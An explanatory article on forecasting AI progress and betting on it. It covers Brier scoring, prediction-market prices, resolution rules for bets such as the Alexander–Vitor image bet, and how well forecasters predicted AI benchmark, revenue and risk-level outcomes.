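# Which AI-related questions are forecastable enough to bet on

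## What makes an AI question forecastable, and what makes it worth a bet?

A forecast here is a probability attached to an event that has not happened yet, such as "70% that some model will score above 80% on this test by December". People make forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) in surveys, in tournaments and on prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs. Only some AI questions are worth the effort of forecasting, and even a question that a person can forecast well may be a poor bet.

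A question is forecastable if some available method reliably beats a naive baseline, such as "nothing will change", "the recent trend will continue" or a flat 50%. It is worth a bet if the forecaster's probability differs from the price on offer by more than the costs of betting and the likely error in that probability. Forecastability depends on the world and on the methods people have, but the value of a bet also depends on what other people have already worked out, because their opinions set the price.

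### Scoring a probability

One outcome says little about one forecast. A forecaster who said 80% and saw the event fail may still have judged the odds correctly. Over many questions, though, a score can tell good forecasters from bad ones. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score that now carries his name, for use on weather forecasts. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between that number and the stated probability, square it, and average over all the questions. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. (Brier's own version adds the squares for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his figures run from 0 to 2. The figures below are half of his.)

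The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so no forecaster can remove it. The second is the penalty for stating anything other than the true chance. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% can expect a score of 0.16, one who says 100% can expect 0.20, and one who says 50% can expect 0.25. Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he hopes to do better by putting down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

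Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell on 7% of the occasions when forecasters gave it less than a 20% chance, which is about right, but on only half of those when they gave it 80% or more. The forecasts were still informative, because rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but anyone relying on them would have needed to lower the high probabilities.

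Good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. In one of Brier's examples, it rained on three of ten occasions. Forecasting a 30% chance every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21 (lower is better), but it wouldn't have distinguished wet days from dry ones. The actual forecasts scored just under 0.10 because they mostly gave high probabilities when it rained and low ones when it didn't.

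### Base rates and trends

That constant 30% is a base rate, meaning how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. Good Judgment, the forecasting company that the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, teaches forecasters to start with the base rate. It is a respectable forecast by itself and a good baseline for judging more sophisticated ones, but it has to come from earlier cases. Brier pointed out that a forecaster would not have known the 30% in advance, and that a long-run climate figure of 20% would have scored 0.22 on the same ten days, only slightly worse.

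For a quantity that changes over time, such as a test score or a company's revenue, the counterpart is trend extrapolation, which assumes that the recent rate of change will continue. The statistician Rob Hyndman, in Hyndsight's *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?*, notes that forecasters rarely assume the world will stand still; they assume it will keep changing in the way it has been changing. Assuming no change is cruder, but it can be surprisingly hard to beat. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 openly available language models on 12 sets of dated questions and tried to predict each model's accuracy on the next period's questions. Compared with averaging all past results, repeating the latest result cut the average error by about a third at yearly steps and about a fifth at monthly steps. At monthly steps, every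 method that fitted the course of past scores did better still. The study measured how fixed models handle newer material, and those scores are steadier than the record score of a whole industry, so the result supports the choice of baselines more than it supports any particular forecast of AI progress.

Hyndman says that how predictable a quantity is depends on how well people understand what drives it, how much data they have, and whether the forecasts themselves affect the result. Electricity demand does well on all three. Exchange rates have plenty of data, but their drivers are poorly understood, and forecasts affect them because people who believe a rate will rise pay more at once. AI questions are spread across this range. Benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) produce frequent, public numbers, while there is no data series for the effect of AI on society a generation from now.

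### Which questions repay the work

Tetlock and Dan Gardner turned this into a rule in their book *Superforecasting*, and Good Judgment still teaches it as "triage". Under this rule, forecasters skip "clocklike" questions, where a rule of thumb gets close to the right answer, and "cloud-like" ones, where even elaborate statistical models do no better than chance. They spend their effort on questions of middling difficulty.

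The first example is whether any leading laboratory will release a new model within the next year. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi-language daily Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, or nearly one a week. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November. At that rate, ordinary bad luck could not produce a year without a release. Something would have to stop every laboratory at once and keep them stopped for the whole year. The question is forecastable, since a forecaster can say 99% and easily beat a baseline of 50%, but a week of research would hardly change the answer.

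For a benchmark score nine months out, by contrast, forecasters have a trend to start from and good reason to adjust it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted scores for the end of 2025, roughly a year ahead. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, the best score was 24.5% when the survey opened, the median forecast was 60% and the outcome was 72.6%. The median forecast missed by about 13 points, while a forecast of "no change" would have missed by 48. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the best score was already 71.7%, the median forecast was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%. There the median forecast did only slightly better than "no change", missing by 7 points rather than 9. Two benchmarks are little evidence of forecasting skill in general, and "no change" is easy to beat when scores keep rising.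 A continued trend is a harder baseline to beat. On a third benchmark, of cybersecurity tasks, the median forecast was 20 points too low, and Epoch AI suspects this was partly because forecasters failed to extrapolate the existing trend.

Trends also break. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 2% in late 2024. Then, before the year ended, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this result already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. A forecaster with good reason to expect a new kind of model had information that the trend line didn't reflect, so research can make this sort of question worth a bet.

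We have no reason to think that a forecast of what AI will be like in 2050 is better than a guess. Half of the respondents in the same survey expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that comparable systems are several decades away. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected such machines by 2030 and those who expected them later did about equally well on the 2025 questions, so those results don't show which long-range view to trust. Much nearer events have also surprised good forecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that "superforecasters", people with outstanding records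 in earlier forecasting tournaments, had given this outcome a 2.3% chance.

How forecastable a question is can change over time. Tetlock and Gardner's example of a hopeless question was who would win an American presidential election twelve years away, but that question becomes tractable once there are candidates. An AI question can likewise become forecastable as its date approaches, and eventually become easy to predict.

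### Reading a price as a probability

A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. People usually read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance, and *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) gives a theoretical basis for doing so. It models traders with different beliefs, who buy or sell more contracts the further the price is from their own probability. In the simplest version, a trader with wealth y who believes the chance is q, facing a price π, wants to hold y(q − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts, where a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales balance only when π equals the average belief, with richer traders' beliefs given more weight if they differ from those of poorer traders. Under other assumptions about attitudes to risk, the price differs from the average belief, but usually not by much,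 and least between 20 and 80 cents.

The price reflects how likely people think an outcome is on average, not the share of people who expect it. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls found that about 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. The two figures are compatible because many of those people thought he was only slightly more likely to win than his opponent.

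An average belief can be wrong. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a comparison of the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, finds that how closely prices match actual frequencies depends on the subject, the time left to run and the size of the trade. Very low prices are especially hard to interpret. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined about 588 million Polymarket trades. Contracts bought for less than 10 cents lost 6.3% on average when each market counted equally, but gained 4.1% when the researchers grouped related markets into events and counted each event equally. A price of 5 cents therefore means that an outcome is unlikely, but it is not a precise estimate of the probability.

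### Forecastable and worth a bet

Before costs, buying a contract at price π when the true chance is q has an expected profit of q − π, and betting against the event has an expected profit of π − q. The gap between q and π is the bettor's edge, provided that the bettor is right about q. Forecastable and unforecastable questions can each have a gap or lack one, so all four combinations occur. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

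| | Price close to the forecaster's probability | Price far from the forecaster's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastable | A laboratory releases a model within a year: forecast 99%, price 98 cents. No bet. | A benchmark passes a set score in nine months: forecast 75%, price 50 cents. Worth a bet. |
| Not forecastable beyond 50% | An even chance at a price of 50 cents. No bet. | An even chance at a price of 90 cents. Worth betting against, if the 50% is well founded. |

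Many confident people go wrong in the top left cell. A buyer at 98 cents can gain 2 cents or lose 98. If the true chance is 99%, the expected profit is 1 cent, before any fees and the cost of tying up the money until the contract pays. Actual returns at the top of the price range have been about that small. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, contracts bought at 90 cents or more and held to the end earned, before fees, 0.28% when each market was weighted equally and 0.83% when each dollar was.

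A question can be worth a bet even when nobody can forecast it, as in the bottom right cell. If a contract on heads in a fair coin toss costs 90 cents, the opposing contract costs about 10 cents and pays $1 half the time, for an expected profit of about 40 cents. The Brier score, where lower is better, also penalizes the overconfidence: on the same toss, a forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The bettor doesn't need any insight into which way the event will go, but does need good grounds for thinking that nobody else has any either.

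How much weight the 50% deserves then depends on where it came from. One person may have counted twenty comparable product launches and found that ten met their announced date, while another says "fifty-fifty" without having looked into the matter. The first has evidence against a price of 90 cents, although the sellers of the contract may know something about this particular launch. The second has no evidence, so they should treat the price as the best information available and move their estimate most of the way towards it.

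The same caution applies to the top right cell. A forecast of 75% against a price of 50 cents is worth acting on if it is accurate to within about ten points, but there may be no edge if it could easily be off by thirty.

A question about AI therefore has to get through several tests before money belongs on it:

- Can it be settled? Without a rule, written in advance, for deciding how the question came out, there is nothing to score and nothing to pay.
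- Have people forecast questions of this kind well before, at this distance? Success with benchmark scores a year ahead does not carry over to the economy in ten years' time.
- Does it fall within the forecaster's own competence? A method that works in expert hands may not work in a newcomer's.
- Who is on the other side? A generous price may be a mistake, or it may come from someone who has already seen the result.
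- Is the price good enough? The gap has to cover costs and the likely error in the forecast, and its size also governs how much to stake.

A question that fails any one of them is a question to leave alone, however interesting it may be.

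## Can the outcome be settled without dispute?

Two people who bet against each other will later have to agree on what happened. That is much easier if they have written down beforehand how to decide. These instructions are called resolution rules.

A bet from August 2026 shows what the rules have to cover. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that AI would set off explosive economic growth, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person bet $240,000 that it wouldn't. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier.

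| What the rules must fix | The growth bet |
|---|---|
| Source | A named data series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) |
| Version | Any BEA release that shows a qualifying quarter. Between 14.5% and 15.5%, BEA's third estimate for that quarter decides. Revisions after settlement don't count. |
| Date | The fast-growth side wins as soon as a quarter qualifies. Otherwise it loses when BEA first publishes the last quarter of 2033. |
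| Judge | A neutral arbiter for disputes, whom the parties have not yet chosen |
| Corner cases | A rebound from a recession doesn't count. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the parties will still divide by the number of humans. |

The weak point is that if BEA abandons the series, people already in dispute over a large sum will have to agree on a judge.

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, devised the clairvoyance test to check this kind of drafting. A question passes if someone who knows every fact about the future, but not what the question's writer had in mind, could answer it without making a judgement call. The clairvoyant could say yes or no to whether the BEA series will rise by 15% under the rules above, but would have to ask what "explosive" growth means.

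A question must pass the test, but it may still be impossible to settle, because a clairvoyant doesn't need anyone to publish the data. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and settles forecasting questions automatically. An expert checked 100 of its questions and found three that had to be voided, meaning cancelled without a result, because data was missing. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the permitted sources for the other two never published the figure. The researchers estimate that about 4% of their questions need voiding, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on the forecasting site Metaculus. Few of their questions are about AI, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often AI questions will need voiding.

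### How AI questions fail

AI questions often depend on numbers from companies and research groups that keep changing what they measure, and sometimes stop measuring it altogether. The 2025 AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from "medium" to "high", and the median forecast was a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, and the organisers voided the question, as Epoch AI reports. They could have argued for "no", since the rating never reached "high", but that would have rewarded forecasters who gave low odds for a change in company policy. OpenAI also assigned the ratings itself, so respondents had to predict what the company would be willing to report as well as what its models could do.

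A test can also keep its name while its contents change. Tier 4, the top tier of the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, had 50 problems when it launched in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) presents a corrected edition with 43, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The terms of a bet on "60% on Tier 4" now need to specify the edition.

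OpenAI no longer treats SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, as a useful measure of coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. In its review of the 2025 survey, Epoch AI had assumed an error rate of 5% to 10% and doubted that faulty problems were holding scores near 80%. The audit makes that explanation more plausible, so flaws in the benchmark may be part of the reason the median forecast was too high.

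A result can change even after it is settled. Epoch AI first reported the best 2025 score on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. A contract on whether the score would pass 70% would have paid one side before the correction and the other side after it. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, the organisers settled on Gemini 3 Pro's score, which covered only five of the problems. Epoch AI notes that two other leading models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

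A model's score can depend as much on the harness as on the model. A harness is the software that presents a task to a model, manages what it remembers and carries out its actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) gives two scores, published on the same day, for the same model on a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with another that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare across companies. If people had bet on "a score above 90%" without naming a harness, both sides could have claimed to have won.

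The scoring rule can make an even larger difference. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gave 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. The largest figure is over 20 times the smallest, and METR did not consider any of them robust. It had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A bet on whether a model can handle a 40-hour task therefore has to wait for a better set of tasks, whatever scoring rule the bettors choose.

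Some questions can't be settled without dispute because their central term has no agreed meaning. The usual example is "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). A discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* compares two descriptions of advanced AI from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The first is a model that would seem like a well-educated person during an hour's conversation, and the second is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A model could meet the first description years before any meets the second, so even someone who could see the future couldn't give a date for AGI without knowing which one the bettor meant.

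### An audit of the public record

Costa (2026) tried to forecast when leading AI systems would reach various capability milestones by relating capability to training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, and projecting that relationship forward. He couldn't, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* is his audit of the reasons.

Costa collected public records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. He then checked whether compute and capability figures existed for the same systems, whether scores from successive versions of a test were comparable, and whether the evidence came from independent sources.

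Costa found the most serious problem in his first check. He had compute estimates for 43 systems and METR time horizons for 26, but both for only seven. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had compute estimates but no time horizons. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every 2026 release in his sample. He could draw a line through the seven points, but he couldn't tell whether compute, better algorithms or changes in testing had produced the improvement. He also couldn't treat the missing figures as random, because companies decide what to disclose.

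The second check shows how a new version of a test can change a trend. METR had measured seven systems on both the old and new versions of its task set, and Costa found that each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. In a hypothetical case where the time horizon doubles every seven months on the old version, it would grow about 11-fold over two years on that version and about 18-fold on the new one. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only seven systems, and Costa's confidence interval runs from almost no change in growth rate to nearly twice the change he estimated.

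Third, 52 of the 71 measurements and other quantitative findings in his record came from a single METR programme. A flaw in that programme's method could affect all 52.

Costa's audit is a single-author preprint. He chose the systems partly to suit his intended analysis, so his percentages describe his sample rather than the whole field. His result blocks only forecasts that rely on compute, and he accepts that extending scores over calendar time, which requires no compute data, can be useful. For bettors, the audit is mainly a warning about questions that depend on undisclosed figures. "Will a company train a model with ten times the compute of its last one?" is clear enough that a clairvoyant could answer it, but the bettors may never learn the answer.

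### A three-year bet about five pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander was testing DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. It often drew the right things in the wrong arrangement. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. A commenter called Vitor thought the problem was much more fundamental and offered to bet on it.

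Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would take the best image generator available, with Alexander choosing which, and have it make ten images for each of five prompts:

- a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder
- an oil painting set in a factory, where a man is "looking at a cat wearing a top hat"
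- digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- a 3D image of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". Otherwise Vitor would win $100. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

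These were good terms for an informal bet, and the limit of ten images soon proved useful. When Alexander tried several newer generators that summer, Google's Parti got two prompts right within ten images and a third on the eleventh. Without the limit, he and Vitor could have argued about whether the third prompt counted.

The phrase "in every particular" was harder to apply. In September 2022 Alexander wrote in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that another Google model, Imagen, had succeeded with the cat, the llama and the basketball. Because Imagen would not draw people, he had replaced them with robots, which the original terms didn't mention. He accepted one robot as a farmer partly because it wore a hat. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, rejecting a farmer who stood in front of a cathedral rather than inside it. The terms also didn't provide for an early win, since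 they called for a test in June 2025.

Many readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to label data and evaluate AI output, asked ten of its raters to judge the images. Nine accepted the best cat picture. The raters split five to five on the best llama, partly over whether the object behind it was a bell. None thought the robot looked like a farmer. Some noticed that the second prompt is unclear about whether the man or the cat should wear the hat. Surge AI concluded that only the cat had clearly passed and that the bet should continue. (Surge AI gave the stake as $3,000, not $100.) On 8 October 2022, Alexander used *Mistakes*, his public list of errors, to withdraw his claim to have won.

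The Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) made the outcome depend on whether Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, was satisfied. Forecasters therefore had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the pictures would get. The community forecast was 90% that a model would win. In January 2024 Chen ruled, in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, that neither model had done enough. DALL-E 3 had succeeded with the cat and the farmer, but it needed three successes. The 90% forecast therefore earned a poor Brier score of 0.81.

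The disagreements continued as the models improved. In late 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* credited Google's Imagen 3 with four of the five prompts. Alexander counted only three when he assessed a claim from that December about the same model. He could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he decided to wait for the agreed date.

On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT's 4o model, and all five pictures matched their prompts on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander then asked Vitor for his $100.

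Nearly all the disputes arose while the models were close to the threshold, when one ambiguous object, such as a globe that might be a bell, could decide the result. By 2025 the models had passed the threshold by two prompts, so one doubtful basketball no longer mattered. Bettors can't know in advance whether the result will be close, but they can agree on what to do if it is, as the parties to the growth bet did with their rule for results between 14.5% and 15.5%.

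### Clear questions and important ones

Settling the bet didn't end the argument that led to it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, accepted that Alexander had won on the specifics. But in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he disputed that AI had mastered "compositionality", the ability to build or understand a whole from its parts. Alexander himself gave 4o a harder prompt, for one picture containing a fox, a basketball, a newspaper, a raven and a key, and it made mistakes.

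Making a question precise enough to settle often means replacing what people care about with something easier to check. The growth bet has this problem too. Its title refers to AI-driven growth, but its rules don't require AI to be the cause, so the fast-growth side would win even if the growth came from something else. That side would also lose if AI transformed daily life without raising measured output by 15% in a year. Leaving the cause out of the rules was probably still wise, since economists could dispute it for decades.

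One remedy, which Tetlock and Gardner recommend in *Superforecasting*, is to ask a cluster of narrow questions that bear on the same large one. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage that lists ten tasks instead of relying on the word "AGI". Four are tasks one might expect of ordinary adults, two require expert ability, and four would test the most accomplished people. The bettors left out physical tasks, so even ten questions don't cover everything people might mean by general intelligence. Clusters work better when the questions use different sources, because a fault in a single source, such as METR's task set, could spoil every question that depends on it.

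Settling a bet usually still takes some judgement. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews a forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The forecaster at first thought events had clearly proved it wrong, then found the matter more ambiguous. A better rule might specify the journals, how much of the work the AI must do, and whether the paper must be submitted, accepted or published. Someone would still have to decide whether a particular paper qualifies. The bettors should name that judge and a substitute in advance because, as Alexander found with Chen, a judge may be unavailable when needed. Agreeing beforehand on examples of passes and failures would also help forecasters predict how strict the judge will be.

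For published figures, the rules should name a second source in case the first disappears, and specify when to void the question if both fail. The voiding rule affects what a contract is worth. Let v be the chance that the question can't be settled, q the chance of "yes" if it can, and π the price of a "yes" contract. If voiding returns the buyer's money, the expected profit is (1 − v)(q − π). If a question that can't be settled counts as "no", it is (1 − v)q − π. At a price of 45 cents, with q at 50% and v at 8% (the Metaculus rate), a buyer can expect to make 4.6 cents with a refund but only 1 cent without one.

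Even with the refund, q, the chance of "yes" among questions that aren't refunded, could be lower than the chance that a company's models reach the next risk level. The company might be more likely to drop a risk category just when its models are about to reach that level, and many questions that would have resolved "yes" would then end in refunds.

### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose two people disagree about whether AI will soon be able to pick up a new game as well as a person can. A clairvoyant would want to know which games, which people, and how soon. The bettors could use ARC-AGI-3 and write this instead:

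> Will the ARC Prize Foundation publish, by 30 June 2027, a verified score of at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 for any AI model, using its Standard harness and its Semi-Private games? Only the edition of the games and harness in use on 1 January 2027 counts. Corrections to a score count only if the foundation publishes them by 14 July 2027. If its website is unavailable, the latest copy in the Internet Archive is used. If the foundation stops testing new models on this edition before any model reaches 90%, the question is void and both sides get their money back. A named person with no stake settles disputes, and a named substitute does so if that person cannot be reached within two weeks.

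Before agreeing to these terms, the bettors should check that no model has already reached 90%. They should also read the foundation's testing policy, because a strong model cannot count toward a "yes" if the foundation never tests it.

The new question covers only one family of games, and a model could reach 90% using far more attempts or money than a person would need. The bettors could partly make up for this by adding a second question about a commercial game released after the model's training ended. They would give the model and ten first-time players the same number of hours to play, then ask whether the model finished with a higher score than the median player.

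## Which kinds of AI question have forecasters got right, and how far ahead?

The clearest record of forecasts a year ahead comes from the 2025 AI Digest survey, in which the same people answered several kinds of question about the same year. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked about the end of 2025. Most of its 421 respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior: 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less.

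The table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The last two columns give the size of the error for the median and for a forecast of "no change".

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Median's error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 16.7 points |
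| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 9.2 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion | $25.7 billion |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

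The median beat "no change" on all five benchmarks and on revenue, but did much worse than "no change" on public concern.

### Where the 2025 forecasts went wrong

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast owed a lot to luck. OpenAI announced o3, the model behind that year's jump in the record, while the survey was open. The median forecast was roughly 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and roughly 10 points too high among those who answered after it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the survey's leaderboard included 138 people who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after. The combined median fell between those of the two groups and happened to nearly match the result.

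Forecasters who answered later may also have started from too high a number. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, but the outcome depended on Epoch AI's measurements, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

On Cybench, many respondents expected laboratories to withhold high scores, since a model that does well on hacking exercises may attract unwelcome scrutiny, but the laboratories published them. On OSWorld, the more cautious respondents thought the tasks required a model to interpret what was on the screen, which language models did badly. Epoch AI points out that a model can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high rather than too low. Respondents predicted a score close to 90% because laboratories were working hard on that test and, they reasoned, scores usually climb quickly towards the ceiling once they start to rise.

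The revenue forecast was proportionally the largest underestimate, with the outcome 1.9 times the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, so anyone who multiplied it by a year's growth left out four months. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, which would have closed about 40% of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents said they were extending a rate of two to three times a year, but revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

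Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, but only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it. On the benchmarks, the figure was between 70% and 87%, so people had a reasonable idea of how far off they might be. This excludes OSWorld, whose score Epoch AI later corrected.

Public concern about AI barely changed. Some of the forecasters with the highest estimates expected job losses and safety worries to alarm voters, but Epoch AI suspects that most forecasters simply picked a small round number such as 1% or 2%.

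The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The organisers voided a fourth question, on persuasion. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. The weapons forecast accounted for most of that score. Respondents focused on whether models would invent new kinds of threat, and were probably right that they would not, but giving substantial help to people with only basic training was also enough to meet OpenAI's definition.

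AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran a new survey for 2026 that closed on 25 January. Most of its questions are about the end of the year, so it cannot yet add to the record of how accurate forecasters have been.

### Two to three years ahead

Forecasters did much worse in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about longer periods. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, some of them superforecasters and others experts in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

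The next table shows the probabilities that participants gave to results AI systems later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate) | 7.2% | 25% |
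| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still put each below 50%. The four outcomes also provide less evidence than four independent ones would, because the same general improvement in language models drove all of them.

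The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. A bettor who adjusted every forecast in the tournament towards faster progress would have improved the AI forecasts and made the climate ones worse.

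Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either, and there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Neither reason applies to AI benchmarks, where predicting no change would have missed by nearly 50 points on two of the 2025 questions.

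### Why benchmark forecasts improved after 2022

How far ahead people were forecasting can't fully explain the difference between the tournament and the 2025 survey, because forecasters had already failed badly at less than a year. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt began paying people on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict benchmark records for 30 June of each of the next four years. They predicted 12.7% on the MATH benchmark for 2022, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many of them thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The record reached 50.3%, almost entirely because one Google model, Minerva, raised it from about 7%.

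Forecasts for the next year were more accurate overall. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several groups' forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt had published his own in July 2022, just after Minerva was announced. The MATH record of 69.6% was slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU record was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. Both were well within the range he expected. Metaculus forecasts were about as accurate as his or slightly more so. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right but again missed badly on MMLU. Two benchmarks are too few to establish that any group is better than the others.

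Steinhardt also checked his reasoning. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and thought that together they might add about 14 points. The actual gain was 18. He had identified most of the right causes, but had forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data.

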